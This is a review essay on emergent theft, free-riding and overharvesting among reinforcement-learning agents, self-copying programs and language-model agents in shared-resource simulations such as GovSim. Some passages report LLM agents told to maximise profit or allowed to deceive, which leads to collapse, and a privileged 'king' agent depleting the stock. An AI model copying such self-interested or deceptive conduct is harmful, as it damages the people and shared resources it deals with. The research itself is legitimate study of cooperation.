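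On the way to its nightly trade, pink dropped some of its greens at a distance from blue. Orange, which had been near blue, went to collect them, and pink and blue then swapped food undisturbed. This happened in every test run of the fully trained agents.

To find out whether the gift made a difference, Garbus and Pollack took control of pink and stopped it from leaving greens for orange. Orange then stayed close to pink and blue and blocked them by standing on a cell they needed for the swap, which the researchers compare to defending in basketball. When blue put down a fruit for pink, orange moved onto that cell first, where it could take the fruit before pink arrived. The researchers had to steer pink throughout because, on its own, it tried to trade with blue only after leaving something for orange. They did not control orange, however, so its response is good evidence that the greens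 had been keeping it away.

The reward rules explain why pink would go along with this. Half a unit of greens feeds pink for five steps at a reward of 0.1 each, so pink loses at most 0.5 by giving it up, and less if it has more than it can eat. A completed swap is worth about 4.5, so the gift is worthwhile if it raises the chance of completing even one swap by more than a ninth. Orange, which has fruit but no greens, gains 4.5 from the same half unit, because five steps that would have earned 0.1 each now earn 1 each, and it gives up no fruit in return.

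The pattern recurred in three of the ten trials with uneven patches, once in one group of five and twice in the other. Including the original trial, it appeared in four of fifteen. If the three settings are treated alike, that result is compatible with a true rate from about one in ten to one in two. Garbus and Pollack describe the intervention only for the original trial, so it is uncertain whether an unpaid agent would also have blocked trade in the other three.

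### Tolerated theft or a payment to be left alone

Garbus and Pollack call this behaviour tolerated theft, a term from anthropology and biology for giving up a resource because the owner would lose more by defending it than by letting it go. In a typical case, an animal that has eaten its fill from a carcass lets a hungry one take the rest, since the hungry one will fight harder for it. In the Trading Game, they argue, pink would miss the trade if it defended the resource, because it would be busy keeping orange away.

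The greens are worth different amounts to pink and to orange, which fits this description well. Orange's taking of the greens fits less well, because pink puts them down before orange has done anything that night, so orange never takes anything pink is trying to keep. Pink offers the food and gets an undisturbed trade in return, so this is not theft in the sense of taking something without return or consent.

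Research on food sharing among animals has a closer term, harassment avoidance or "sharing-under-pressure". *Effects of food type and abundance on begging and sharing* uses it for captive otters that gave up some of their food after others pestered them until they could not eat in peace. The term overlaps with tolerated theft, though. *The influence of social relationship on food tolerance in wolves and dogs* defines harassment avoidance as giving up a resource because defending it or refusing would leave the owner worse off, which is nearly the usual definition of tolerated theft. Other classifications depend on who moves the food. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* lists active transfers by the owner separately from tolerated theft, and pink's gift is an active transfer.

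"Payment to be left alone" therefore seems the better description of what pink does. It is less clear whether orange treats the greens as payment. Orange may simply go to the nearest free food and be too far away to interfere by the time it has finished. Garbus and Pollack sometimes describe the greens as bait. Leaving the greens right beside the trading pair could separate the two explanations. If orange picked them up and still let the trade go ahead, it would be honouring something like a bargain, but if it then blocked the trade, pink's gift would have worked only as a distraction.

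Either way, orange gains from its ability to do damage, and pink would be better off if orange could not interfere. The arrangement lasts because pink loses so little that it keeps gathering greens and trading them every night.

### What the campfire contributes

Garbus and Pollack also trained five groups of agents with the night penalty cut from 10 to 3, and five with no penalty at all. With a penalty of 3, the agents stayed out late to gather both foods for themselves. They traded less and earned less in total than the agents with a penalty of 10. They also lost more reward to the night penalty, because they spent much longer in the dark. With no penalty, agents sometimes dropped food they could not use, but hardly any gave something back. Agents holding different foods passed close to each other many times without trading.

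Garbus and Pollack conclude that agents need long, idle periods with the same companions to discover a routine as complicated as drop-swap. That is plausible, but the milder night in their experiment had two effects. It gave agents less reason to gather at the fire, and it made collecting both foods alone easier, which reduced the benefit of trading. An experiment that forced agents to specialise but let them roam at night would show which effect matters more.

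The results also depend on the amount of food. If there is too little, the agents eat everything before they can trade, and if there is too much, they can gather fruit one day and greens the next and live on the leftovers without trading. All the reported trials had four agents, so nobody knows whether a larger group would produce more thieves or give a victim enough other partners to avoid them. Finding out with the same methods would be slow, because four agents needed up to four days of computing before a pair traded reliably, and experimental runs with eight needed up to ten days.

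### Fruit Market, where trade had to be built in

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in an environment called Fruit Market. Some agents are good at harvesting apples but get more reward from eating bananas, and the rest are good at harvesting bananas but get more reward from eating apples. When agents could trade only by dropping fruit on the ground or handing it to the nearest agent, they tried these actions a few times and then stopped using them altogether.

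Johanson and colleagues point out that putting fruit down invites theft, because the other agent can take it and leave. Theft never developed, however, because the agents didn't keep putting fruit down. An agent that has just dropped an apple gets the quickest reward by picking it up again and eating it. To discover trade, two agents have to drop different fruit in the same place at the same time, and neither can pick its own back up.

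Trade appeared once the environment handled the exchange. An agent could announce one of 18 offers, such as one apple for one banana. When two nearby agents made compatible offers, the environment moved both goods at once, so neither could take the other's goods without giving its own. Preventing theft this way allowed much more elaborate trade than drop-swap. On a map divided by walls into three regions, prices varied by region. When the researchers cut the number of trees in the middle region to a quarter of the original, half the agents there became merchants, buying a fruit on one side and selling it on the other. Merchants earned 22% more than non-merchants among the region's apple farmers and 32% more among its banana farmers.

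Even protected trade depended on a hunger penalty in Fruit Market, where agents lose a point per step once they have gone 30 steps without eating. When Johanson and colleagues removed this penalty, trade almost vanished. The agents ate their fruit at once, or spent their time on the kind they preferred but harvested badly, and had nothing left to offer. The penalty had made them carry spare fruit, much as the night in the Trading Game brings agents with spare food together. Comparing results from the two environments cannot isolate the effect of the campfire, because the environments differ in too many other ways, including the learning algorithm and the agents' abilities.

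Johanson and colleagues expected that people would manage with the simple actions, and an experiment on theft among people supports this. In *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, participants produced goods and could take each other's at no cost. In five of six sessions they invented "mutual taking", a convention in which each took the other's goods, and exchange displaced theft. Simulations with software agents built to imitate the participants had not predicted this, but the agents adopted the convention once the researchers made it available. Drop-swap is a similar convention, but the agents in the Trading Game found it themselves.

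### Later work on giving and yielding

No study since 2025 appears to have reproduced the result that agents can learn to steal without a built-in stealing action. Two studies from 2026 are related, but *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) gives its programs a built-in way to steal, and *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) deals with cheaters among farmers. Other researchers have studied simpler behaviour that ownership and trade depend on.

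One such behaviour is giving way. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) trained two identical agents whose shortest paths would make them collide. One learned to go straight and the other to go round, depending on which happened to find its reward first. These agents had nothing to own, but respecting another agent's right to a piece of food would need a similar convention about who yields.

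Agents can also struggle to learn to leave something for another agent. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) gave two agents a locked door each and one key to share. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one when both doors are open. An agent therefore loses nothing by putting the key down after using it, and may gain the larger reward. Yet agents trained with each standard algorithm they tried, including PPO, opened both doors less often than agents acting at random.

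An agent in this task cannot tell whether the other one left the key for it. Malenfant and Richards suspected that the agents also lost track of their own actions, so they added each agent's last action to its observations. Agents trained with a simpler algorithm than PPO then learned to pass the key on, though not consistently, while the others still failed. The campfire agents' problem is easier in this respect, because each agent can see the food its partner puts down and gets its reward within a few steps.

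## Free-riders among farming agents and self-copying programs

Farming agents can't keep food from thieves by holding on to it, as agents in the Trading Game could, because a crop has to stand in the open until it ripens, and any passing agent can harvest it. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Gautier Hamon and colleagues found that small groups of agents learned to farm under these conditions, but larger groups did not. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Kunal Jha and colleagues studied 16,384 small programs that could steal energy from one another, and thieves usually remained a minority.

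### Three plants and a pool of water

The farming agents live on a 30-by-30 grid with a pool of water in the middle. Three kinds of plant grow on the grid. The crop can give the largest reward, but a weed that gives no reward crowds it out. A wild plant appears at random, needs no care and gives a reward of 1.

A year has 20 steps of summer and 20 of winter. The crop and the weed grow in summer, drop seeds around them in the last ten steps of the season, and die when winter begins. The following summer, the seeds on each cell compete to sprout, and more weed seeds lower the crop's chances. Agents can help the crop by pulling up weeds, planting crop seeds and carrying water to the soil.

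Water makes the crop spread more seed and raises its value. Under the researchers' formula, a fully grown crop plant that has had no water gives a reward of 0.5, less than a wild plant. One whose soil was wet for ten steps of that season gives 5.5. Most of a watered plant's value therefore comes from the work of watering it, but whichever agent harvests the plant gets the whole reward. Carrying water earns nothing, and neither does pulling up a weed, which takes as much effort as harvesting a plant.

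Each agent has its own neural network and learns only from its own rewards, using the same algorithm (PPO) as the agents in the Trading Game. A group of four first gathered wild plants. Over about half a million training episodes, each roughly 25 years long, the agents gave up most of this foraging and began to farm. They moved around less, weeded in summer, and spread water and crop seeds in winter.

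### Patience and scarce wild food

Agents must value distant rewards to farm, because a cleared and watered field yields its benefits over several years. In the doctoral thesis *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon (2025) tested three discount factors in an earlier version of the simulation. Farming developed fully only with the highest, 0.999 per step. With that factor, a reward five years away keeps 82% of its value, compared with 13% at 0.99, the lowest factor tested.

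Wild food also has to be scarce for the agents to take up farming. When wild plants were abundant, the agents kept foraging, although farming would have earned them more. Hamon points out that the supply of wild plants doesn't affect what a field can yield. Farming is hard to start because an agent that has only learned to carry water, and not yet to weed or wait for the harvest, earns less than one that picks wild plants. Learning by small improvements therefore leads back to foraging. Agents found farming more often when training gave them a larger bonus for varying their actions.

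### Why larger groups did not farm

With the usual random starting positions, farming appeared only in groups of up to about five agents. When Hamon and colleagues had agents start each episode where they had ended the previous one, the limit rose to about ten, perhaps because farmers then began near the water, where they make their fields.

The researchers blame free-riders. Suppose an agent loses 2 units of reward in the time it takes to fetch water, and the water adds 10 units to the crops nearby. If four agents harvest equally, the one that fetched the water gets 2.5 back, a net gain. With five agents it breaks even, and with ten it gets only 1 back, a net loss. It then learns to stop fetching water, and so do the others. The free-riders lose too, because without care the crop almost disappears and everyone has to live on wild plants.

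The free-riding explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers report how much the most active agent watered and weeded, and in large groups even that agent did little by the end of training, so there were no farmers left to exploit. Free-riding could have produced this result, but so could a shortage in which many untrained agents eat the crop before it can drop its seeds. A record of which agents worked and which ate during training would help distinguish between these explanations.

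Hamon's thesis describes groups below the limit in more detail and reports no strong free-riding among four agents. In one run, a single agent carried all the water while another did most of the planting, but in most runs every agent did some of nearly every task. The agents could also protect their crops with an action that stops anyone from harvesting in the surrounding 3-by-3 area for one step. They used it more early in training, when they crowded together, and less once they had spread out. Hamon suggests removing this action to test whether it prevented free-riding.

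### Copying successful agents

Hamon and colleagues then allowed the population to change. An agent whose total reward reaches an upper threshold produces a copy of itself, which joins the next episode with the same policy. An agent whose total falls to a lower threshold dies. The same thresholds apply to farmers and free-riders, regardless of how they earned their reward.

With this rule, farming survived in much larger groups. Farming populations grew to 32 agents, the most the researchers' computing resources allowed, while populations that did not farm stayed at about 15. The amount of crop kept increasing even after the population reached its maximum.

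The researchers call this social learning and describe it as a "firewall" against free-riders. Social learning normally means that an individual changes its behaviour after observing or being taught by others, which no agent in this simulation does. Successful agents leave copies and unsuccessful ones die, which is selection among inherited policies. The researchers also call the copying a minimal substitute for social learning and list the absence of teaching among the model's limitations.

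Imitation and self-copying could have different results. An agent that could observe its neighbours might notice that a free-rider earns more than a farmer, and start free-riding too. Under the copying rule, farmers cannot imitate anyone, though free-riders may still leave more copies than farmers.

It is surprising that copying helps, because free-riders in a mixed group eat the same crop as farmers without doing the work, so they should reach the threshold for copying sooner. The most likely explanation is that a farmer's copy can tend the crop from the start. In a large group without copying, every agent starts untrained, and one that happens to tend some plants may lose most of the harvest to others before it learns that tending is worthwhile. Hamon similarly observed in the thesis that growing populations could avoid collapse because the new agents joined in the work. A free-rider's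 copy adds no food, so a group with many such copies has less to eat and stops growing.

This would not prevent free-riders from spreading within an established group of farmers, at least for a while. The natural test is to add trained free-riders to such a group and count their copies. A run without copying, in which the crop grew slowly and then levelled off, is not a substitute for this test. The population cannot grow without copying, so that run differs from runs with copying in the number of workers as well as in how agents acquire their policies.

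### Why farmers keep farming

In another experiment, the researchers gradually made wild plants scarcer during training and then more plentiful again. The agents took up farming when wild food became scarce and kept farming after it returned. Each episode starts with a new map, so the agents carried over their skill at farming but no fields. Farming could always earn more than foraging, but untrained agents could not discover it while wild food was easy to find. Once agents know how to farm, small steps back towards foraging lower their reward.

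Hamon and colleagues also built a mathematical model without learning, in which the shares of farmers and foragers rise or fall with their payoffs. Farming persists in this model too, but the population returns to foraging if wild plants grow back fast enough.

The model seems to reach this result for a different reason. Wild plants settle at a share of the land equal to

P₃ = μ / (μ + H)

where μ is the rate at which the plants regrow and H is the rate at which agents harvest them. H is 1.0 when everyone forages and 1.4 when everyone farms. If μ is 1, wild plants cover 50% of the land among foragers but only 42% among farmers, so an agent that returns to foraging alone has to search for longer. The farmers in the simulation hardly touched the wild plants, so this is unlikely to be why they kept farming.

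Neither result tells us whether farming would survive an influx of free-riders, since only the supply of wild food changed.

### Programs that copy themselves

The programs in *Tapes Together Strong* change only by mutation and by overwriting one another. Researchers have long studied exploitation among such programs. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes self-copying programs that compete for processor time and memory, and how new ones evolve that exploit others for information or energy. Ray supplied the first self-copying program, whereas Jha and colleagues start with random bytes.

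*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) showed how copying can arise from such a start, in a simulation without stealing. Each program is 32 bytes of machine code for the Z80, a simple processor. The simulation repeatedly joins two programs end to end, runs the combined code and splits it in half again. If the code happens to write one program's bytes over the other's, the split produces two copies of that program.

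The earliest successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they erased programs that could solve the mathematical problems the researchers had set, and the number of problems solved fell. Later copiers used an instruction that moves a whole block of memory at once, so they needed only a few bytes for copying and had room for code that solved problems. Programs that could not copy themselves eventually disappeared, however good they were at the problems.

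### Theft that destroys energy

Jha and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, gave these programs energy and a way to steal it. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and meets a partner, chosen at random in the basic version. A program can hold at most 255 units, and each instruction it executes uses 1 unit. The two run side by side, and each one's chance of executing the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy. A program with 200 units therefore runs four times as fast as a partner with 50.

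One instruction steals energy, but a fifth of what it takes is lost. If the partner loses 16 units, the thief gains 12.8 and 3.2 disappear. An efficient program can copy itself in 11 instructions. With one theft of this size per encounter, a program's energy changes as follows:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program does not steal** | +13 | −3 |
| **Program steals** | +25.8 | +9.8 |

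Stealing brings a program more energy whatever its partner does, as defecting does in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet in runs of six million rounds, stealing stayed rare. (The programs that do not steal are hardly harmless, since they still reproduce by erasing their partners. Jha and colleagues call them cooperative only because they leave the energy intact.)

One reason is that a thief also needs energy to copy itself. Let ε be the energy each program receives per round, L the number of instructions needed for a copy, δ the amount a thief takes from its partner with each of those instructions, and α the fraction of it that the thief keeps. Each instruction then removes 1 + (1 − α)δ units from the pair. If both programs start with nothing saved, a thief runs out of energy before it finishes copying when

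2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

With ε = 24, L = 11 and α = 0.8, the pair has 48 units. A thief that takes 16 units at a time uses 46.2 and just finishes. One that takes 32 would need 81.4 and runs out during the seventh of its 11 instructions, so neither program makes a complete copy. The formula is an approximation, and programs with saved units can withstand more theft.

### Overwriting a thief

Programs that do not steal can also build up savings. When two of them meet, each gains 13 units, so a program can rise from 24 units to the maximum of 255 in 18 undisturbed encounters. If it then meets a thief that has only 24 units, it will execute about 91% of the instructions at first, which gives it a good chance of overwriting the thief before losing much energy.

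Jha and colleagues record a closer contest in detail. The thief started with 157 units and its partner with 200. The thief's first instruction took 16 units from the partner. The partner's first instruction then overwrote the beginning of the thief's code, including that stealing instruction. The thief had another stealing instruction further on, and after using it was ahead by 179 units to 165.

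The thief then returned to the damaged beginning of its code, which sent it to an instruction that made it stop. Its partner then copied itself over all 32 bytes of the thief. Most of the stolen energy stayed in place, but it now belonged to a copy of the program the thief had robbed. This is a single example, so we can't infer from it how often robbed programs win.

### What changes the number of thieves

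Stealing might be rare only because constant mutation breaks the code for it. To test this, Jha and colleagues switched mutation off, then added working self-copiers and thieves to a population of random programs, each as 1% of the total. Thieves spread but stayed below 20%, both when partners were chosen at random and when programs met only their neighbours on a grid. Stealing was less common when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16, as the formula predicts.

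The researchers also varied how much a thief took and how much of it was lost. They shortened the stealing instruction from two bytes to one, so that it would evolve more easily and mutation would break it less often. They ran each of 24 combinations ten times. Averaged over the different levels of loss, the shares of thieves were:

| Energy taken per theft | Share of thieves |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11.1% |
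| 8 | 16.8% |
| 16 | 31.3% |
| 24 | 7.5% |
| 32 | 22.6% |
| 64 | 30.0% |

Making theft more efficient hardly changed the proportion of thieves in the population. It was 21.0% when thieves kept a quarter of what they took, 16.9% when they kept half, 21.3% at three quarters and 20.4% at 95%.

These results suggest that starvation is only part of the explanation. When thieves keep 95%, the formula predicts starvation only if they take more than 67 units at a time, more than any amount tested. When they keep a quarter, it predicts starvation at every amount tested except 4 units. Yet the share of thieves was almost the same in both cases. The formula assumes that a thief steals with every instruction, and real programs may steal less often, but something else must also have limited theft.

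The researchers think the timing of copying matters, and they tested this in a simpler model with 1,000 agents. When two cooperators meet, each gains 2 units of energy. When two thieves meet, each loses 0.5. When a thief meets a cooperator, the thief gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. One of the two agents then replaces the other's strategy with its own, with a probability equal to its share of their combined energy.

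If the model compares two agents' energy after one steals from the other, thieves take over, even though thieves destroy energy when they steal from each other. If a thief and a cooperator each start with 10 units, the thief has 13.5 after the theft and the cooperator has 8, so the thief has a 63% chance of replacing the cooperator.

If the model compares the energy of a cooperator and a thief before the theft, each has a 50% chance of winning, and cooperators take over the population. The winning strategy ends up in both positions and keeps all the energy there, including what the thief stole, so stealing gives the thief no advantage in that contest. Pairs of cooperators gain energy and pairs of thieves lose it, which helps cooperators in later contests.

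Cooperation again took over in this setting when agents could inherit different timing rules as well as different strategies. It also took over when two thieves neither gained nor lost energy by meeting. When two thieves gained 1 unit each, cooperators did not take over but kept a substantial share of the population.

A further experiment with the machine-code programs also suggests that timing affects stealing. The researchers let the richer program in each pair always run first, and fixed each theft at 16 units. Stealing then spread through a large part of the population. It stayed low under the same rules when the program that ran first was chosen at random. In both versions, programs holding more than 128 units no longer received free energy, which made stealing more advantageous for rich programs than in the main experiments.

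Stealing also declined when programs had to earn most of their energy. Each could solve a sum alone or a harder joint sum that used both partners' numbers. Two programs that solved the joint sum received 144 units each, and two that solved their own sums received 120 each. If only one solved the joint sum, it received 48 and its partner received 168. A program therefore always received more by working alone, whatever its partner did. The populations nevertheless came to favour the joint sum. Stealing rose while they were developing the code for the joint sum, then fell again.

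### What would remove the limits

A farming group must grow its food, so free-riders can ruin it by making cultivation no longer worthwhile. A small group is safer because each farmer still eats a good part of what it grows, but adding untrained agents removes that protection. Copying protects larger groups as long as free-riders depend on the farmers around them. This dependence would not limit free-riders that could leave a ruined field and join another group of farmers.

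The basic programs receive energy from outside no matter how many thieves there are, so some thieves can survive indefinitely. They remain a minority as long as other programs can often overwrite them before stolen energy helps them make copies. Thieves would do better if the energy they held after a theft determined which program copied itself, and probably also if other programs could not write to their memory. Jha and colleagues gave every program full access to its partner's code, but note that many real systems restrict such access.

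## Overharvesting a shared stock, where small harms add up

Agents that share a lake or a pasture may have no single thief to resist, because the damage comes from many small excesses. By contrast, a trader in the Trading Game can take back its fruit from a thief, and a robbed program can overwrite the program that stole from it. Cumulative harm from overharvesting has occurred among both reinforcement learners and language-model agents. Since 2024, researchers have tested several remedies on language-model agents. Some help considerably, but mostly while there is still enough for everyone.

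### One extra ton each

Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave at the end of the month doubles, up to that limit:

next month's stock = 2 × (stock − catch), or 100 if that is less

They can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, from a full lake indefinitely. The table gives the stock at the start of each month in three cases.

| Month | All take 10 tons | One takes 11, the rest 10 | All take 11 tons |
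|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 94 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 30 |
| 5 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 38 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Each extra ton caught leaves the next month's stock two tons smaller, because the missing fish would have bred, and this shortfall doubles every month after that. If the total catch exceeds 50 tons by e tons every month, the stock after n months is 2e(2ⁿ − 1) tons below 100. With e = 5, the shortfall is 10 tons after one month, 30 after two and 70 after three.

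Whether the agents can still save the lake depends on how little they can live on. If they can stop fishing altogether, even 30 tons will grow back to 100 in two months. But if each agent needs 7 tons a month, the group needs 35. The stock then grows only if 2 × (stock − 35) is more than the stock, so it has to be above 70 tons. When all five agents take 11 tons each a month, the stock falls to exactly 70 by the start of the third month. If they then cut back to 7 tons each, they can hold it there. If they take 11 again, they start the fourth month with 30 tons, which is less than they need, and can no longer save the lake.

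An agent that foresees this can do little about it alone. Suppose 50 agents share the lake and each takes 1.1 tons a month, when each could safely take 1 ton. One agent's excess lowers the next month's stock by only 0.2 tons. If that agent stops fishing, the other 49 still take 53.9 tons a month, and the fish still run out in the fourth month. Trial and error doesn't help much either, because the loss comes later than the gain.

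### Apples, a beam and private territory

Twelve reinforcement learners overharvested a shared stock of apples, then partly learned to avoid doing so, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). The agents move around a grid and earn rewards by picking apples. A picked apple grows back faster when other apples are near. Its chance of returning at each step is 10% if there are more than four apples within two cells, 5% if there are three or four, and 1% if there are one or two. If there are none, it never returns, so a patch that the agents pick bare stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

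Each agent also has a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit brings no reward or penalty to either agent, but the removed agent can't pick apples while it is gone. Each agent learns only from its own rewards. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so agents could learn restraint with this algorithm when no one else would take the apples they left.

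One agent's score is a poor guide to how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures. In the formulas, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in a game, and Rᵢ is agent i's total reward.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | ΣRᵢ / T | The group's reward per step |
| Equality | 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ\|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (2NΣRᵢ) | 1 if all agents earn the same |
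| Sustainability | Average of tᵢ over all agents | tᵢ is the average step at which agent i earns its rewards |
| Peace | (NT − steps lost to the beam) / T | Average number of agents still in play |

If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, for example, equality is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. Sustainability is about 500 if agents pick at a steady rate for all 1,000 steps, and about 250 if they pick steadily until step 500 and then find nothing. A group of twelve agents that never use the beam has a peace score of 12.

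For roughly the first 900 games, apples were plentiful. The agents began by wandering at random and gradually learned to head for dense patches. They found no benefit in the beam and stopped using it. Then they became so good at picking that sustainability collapsed. At the low point, around game 1,500, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when moving at random. In one game from this period, no apples were left after about 500 steps.

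The recovery began when agents discovered that they could use the beam to keep a rival away from the last few apples. They then began to use it even when apples were more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. The beam saved the apples by reducing how many agents picked at once. When Perolat and colleagues disabled it, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

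The researchers then gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to see whether it would claim a territory, and it did. It patrolled a small part of the map, drove the others out and kept a healthy stock there, since it could expect to pick whatever grew back. Outside this territory, the other eleven stripped the map, and each generally earned less than the owner.

Inequality also arose when all twelve agents had the beam, on maps with walled regions that had a single entrance. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance took most of the rewards for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded on a map where the regions were equally rich, but lasted when one region had denser apples. When there were more entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn had no such advantage.

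Late in training, an agent that used the beam earned more than one that did not, regardless of how many others used it. The beam had eased one social dilemma and created another, because the group's average reward would have been highest if seven agents had not used it, but each of those seven would have earned more by using it.

### Language models in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether language-model agents, which can read the rules, do the arithmetic and negotiate, avoid this trap. Five agents that all run the same model fish for up to 12 months in a lake with the same 100-ton limit and doubling rule. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and then talk. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other versions keep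 the arithmetic but replace the fish, one with grass for sheep and the other with clean river water that factories pollute.

Most of the 15 models failed to preserve the stock. GPT-4o did best, preserving it for all 12 months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (47%), GPT-4 Turbo (40%), Qwen-110B (20%) and GPT-4 (7%). With most of the weaker models, the stock lasted only a month or two.

Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor foresight. When they asked models individually how much to harvest, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also sustained the stock longer. When the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, the stock lasted four months longer on average.

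They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gives the agents the sustainable limit, so the improvement may come from the number rather than from moral reasoning. Giving agents the question without the number would show how much each contributes.

Talking also helped. Agents built on four of the stronger models overused the stock 22% more when they could not communicate. But their agreements were fragile. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, and the others persuaded it to take less.

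Agents that cannot talk have another difficulty if they all run the same model, because they tend to make the same choices. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that asking each agent to predict the others did not solve this, since each mostly reproduced its own reasoning. They instead had each agent work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the stock, and then take the share for its publicly known role. In GovSim without communication, this raised the total catch from 207 to 400.

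### How newer models do

Some newer models manage a full lake without help, but the results vary widely. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models in a stricter version of GovSim. Each agent needs 7 tons a round, and an agent that falls short and can't cover the gap from savings drops out permanently. The agents can still talk to each other.

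With GPT-5.4 Mini, all five agents survived all 12 rounds in every run. They took an average of exactly 7 tons each per round, leaving 15 tons of the sustainable catch unused. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, all five survived in three of five runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all five never survived in any run, and they emptied the lake in fewer than three rounds on average. With Mistral Large 3, the lake survived every time, but an average of only 1.6 of the five agents did, because the others caught less than they needed.

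Five runs per model give only a rough ranking, and none of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. Still, the results show that newer models don't necessarily avoid the problem, and that a group can be failing even when its shared stock is thriving, which measuring the stock alone would miss.

### Copying success or agreeing on a norm

Many remedies draw on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities govern shared resources themselves. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested two ways for agents to learn norms from one another. Agents could see how well others were doing and imitate the successful ones, and they could propose and vote on a norm for the whole group. They could also give up some of their own payoff to punish individual offenders.

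The stock in this simulation regrows differently. If agents leave R tons in a lake that can hold K, it grows by

rR(1 − R/K)

before the next round. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full, where it equals rK/4. The lake can therefore supply at most 5% of its capacity per round in the harsh environment, where r is 0.2, and 15% in the rich one, where r is 0.6. The agents don't know the formula and have to infer the effects of their catches from what happens. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves, and otherwise after 50 rounds.

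Groups with neither imitation nor voting lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Imitation alone raised the average only slightly, to 17.6, while voting alone raised it to 27.1. Among agents that started with selfish norms, groups that could only vote lasted 38.2 rounds, sometimes longer than groups that could both imitate and vote.

Gupta and colleagues explain that imitators may copy short-term winners. An agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock runs down, as does a free-riding farmer until there is too little to harvest. Voting, by contrast, lets agents choose a norm for its expected effect on the whole group. But norms can also encourage too much restraint. In the rich environment, groups of smaller models that started with altruistic norms sometimes caught so little that an agent starved.

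### Elected leaders and kings

A leader can propose a common limit even if nobody has to obey it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Each round, candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive propose harvesting policies, and the other agents vote. The winner leads the discussion and reports on the catch, but each agent still decides for itself how much to take.

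Groups with elected leaders collected 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups with no leader. Voters mostly chose candidates who cared about the group. However, part of the benefit may come from the candidates' own fishing. Four of the eight agents in a typical elected group were candidates with assigned personalities, and the altruistic ones sometimes caught very little. An experiment that kept the same agents but cancelled the election would separate the effect of their fishing from the effect of electing a leader.

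Elections were not the best arrangement for every group. With GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, the outcomes over a maximum of six rounds were:

| Leadership | Rounds survived | Total catch | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 179 | 0.79 |
| Permanent, group-minded | 5.8 | 221 | 0.97 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 101 | 0.78 |

A good permanent leader did better than elections on all three measures, and a bad one ruined the group almost at once. The main advantage of elections is that voters can replace a bad leader if they have a good candidate and reliable information. When the candidates leaned towards self-interest and the instructions allowed deception, elected groups lasted only 1.8 rounds.

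The leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' experiment had influence but no special right to the stock. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four agents more power over a similar stock. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same catch limit as they do. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left. GPT-5 agents preserved the stock in every run when all four had equal power, and also under a boss, but under a king the stock collapsed every time. With GPT-4o agents, the stock survived even under a king, who took little until the final round and then took a large share.

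The game among equals was easier than GovSim. Each round, every agent receives a quarter of the remaining stock's value in addition to what it earns from taking. An agent that takes another 3 dollars from the stock gains 1 point and loses 0.75, so it gives up only a quarter of a point by holding back. Even so, o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, preserved the stock in only 40% of runs among equals.

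### Reputation

Agents can also protect themselves by avoiding partners with a bad record. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, had 20 agents rate one another after each encounter, pass on gossip and decide whom to deal with again. By the last five rounds, the agents cooperated much more than agents without this system:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving energy | Investment |
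|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the benefit came from the ratings. About 90% of the gossip in the energy game was positive, so it probably gave agents little warning about whom to avoid.

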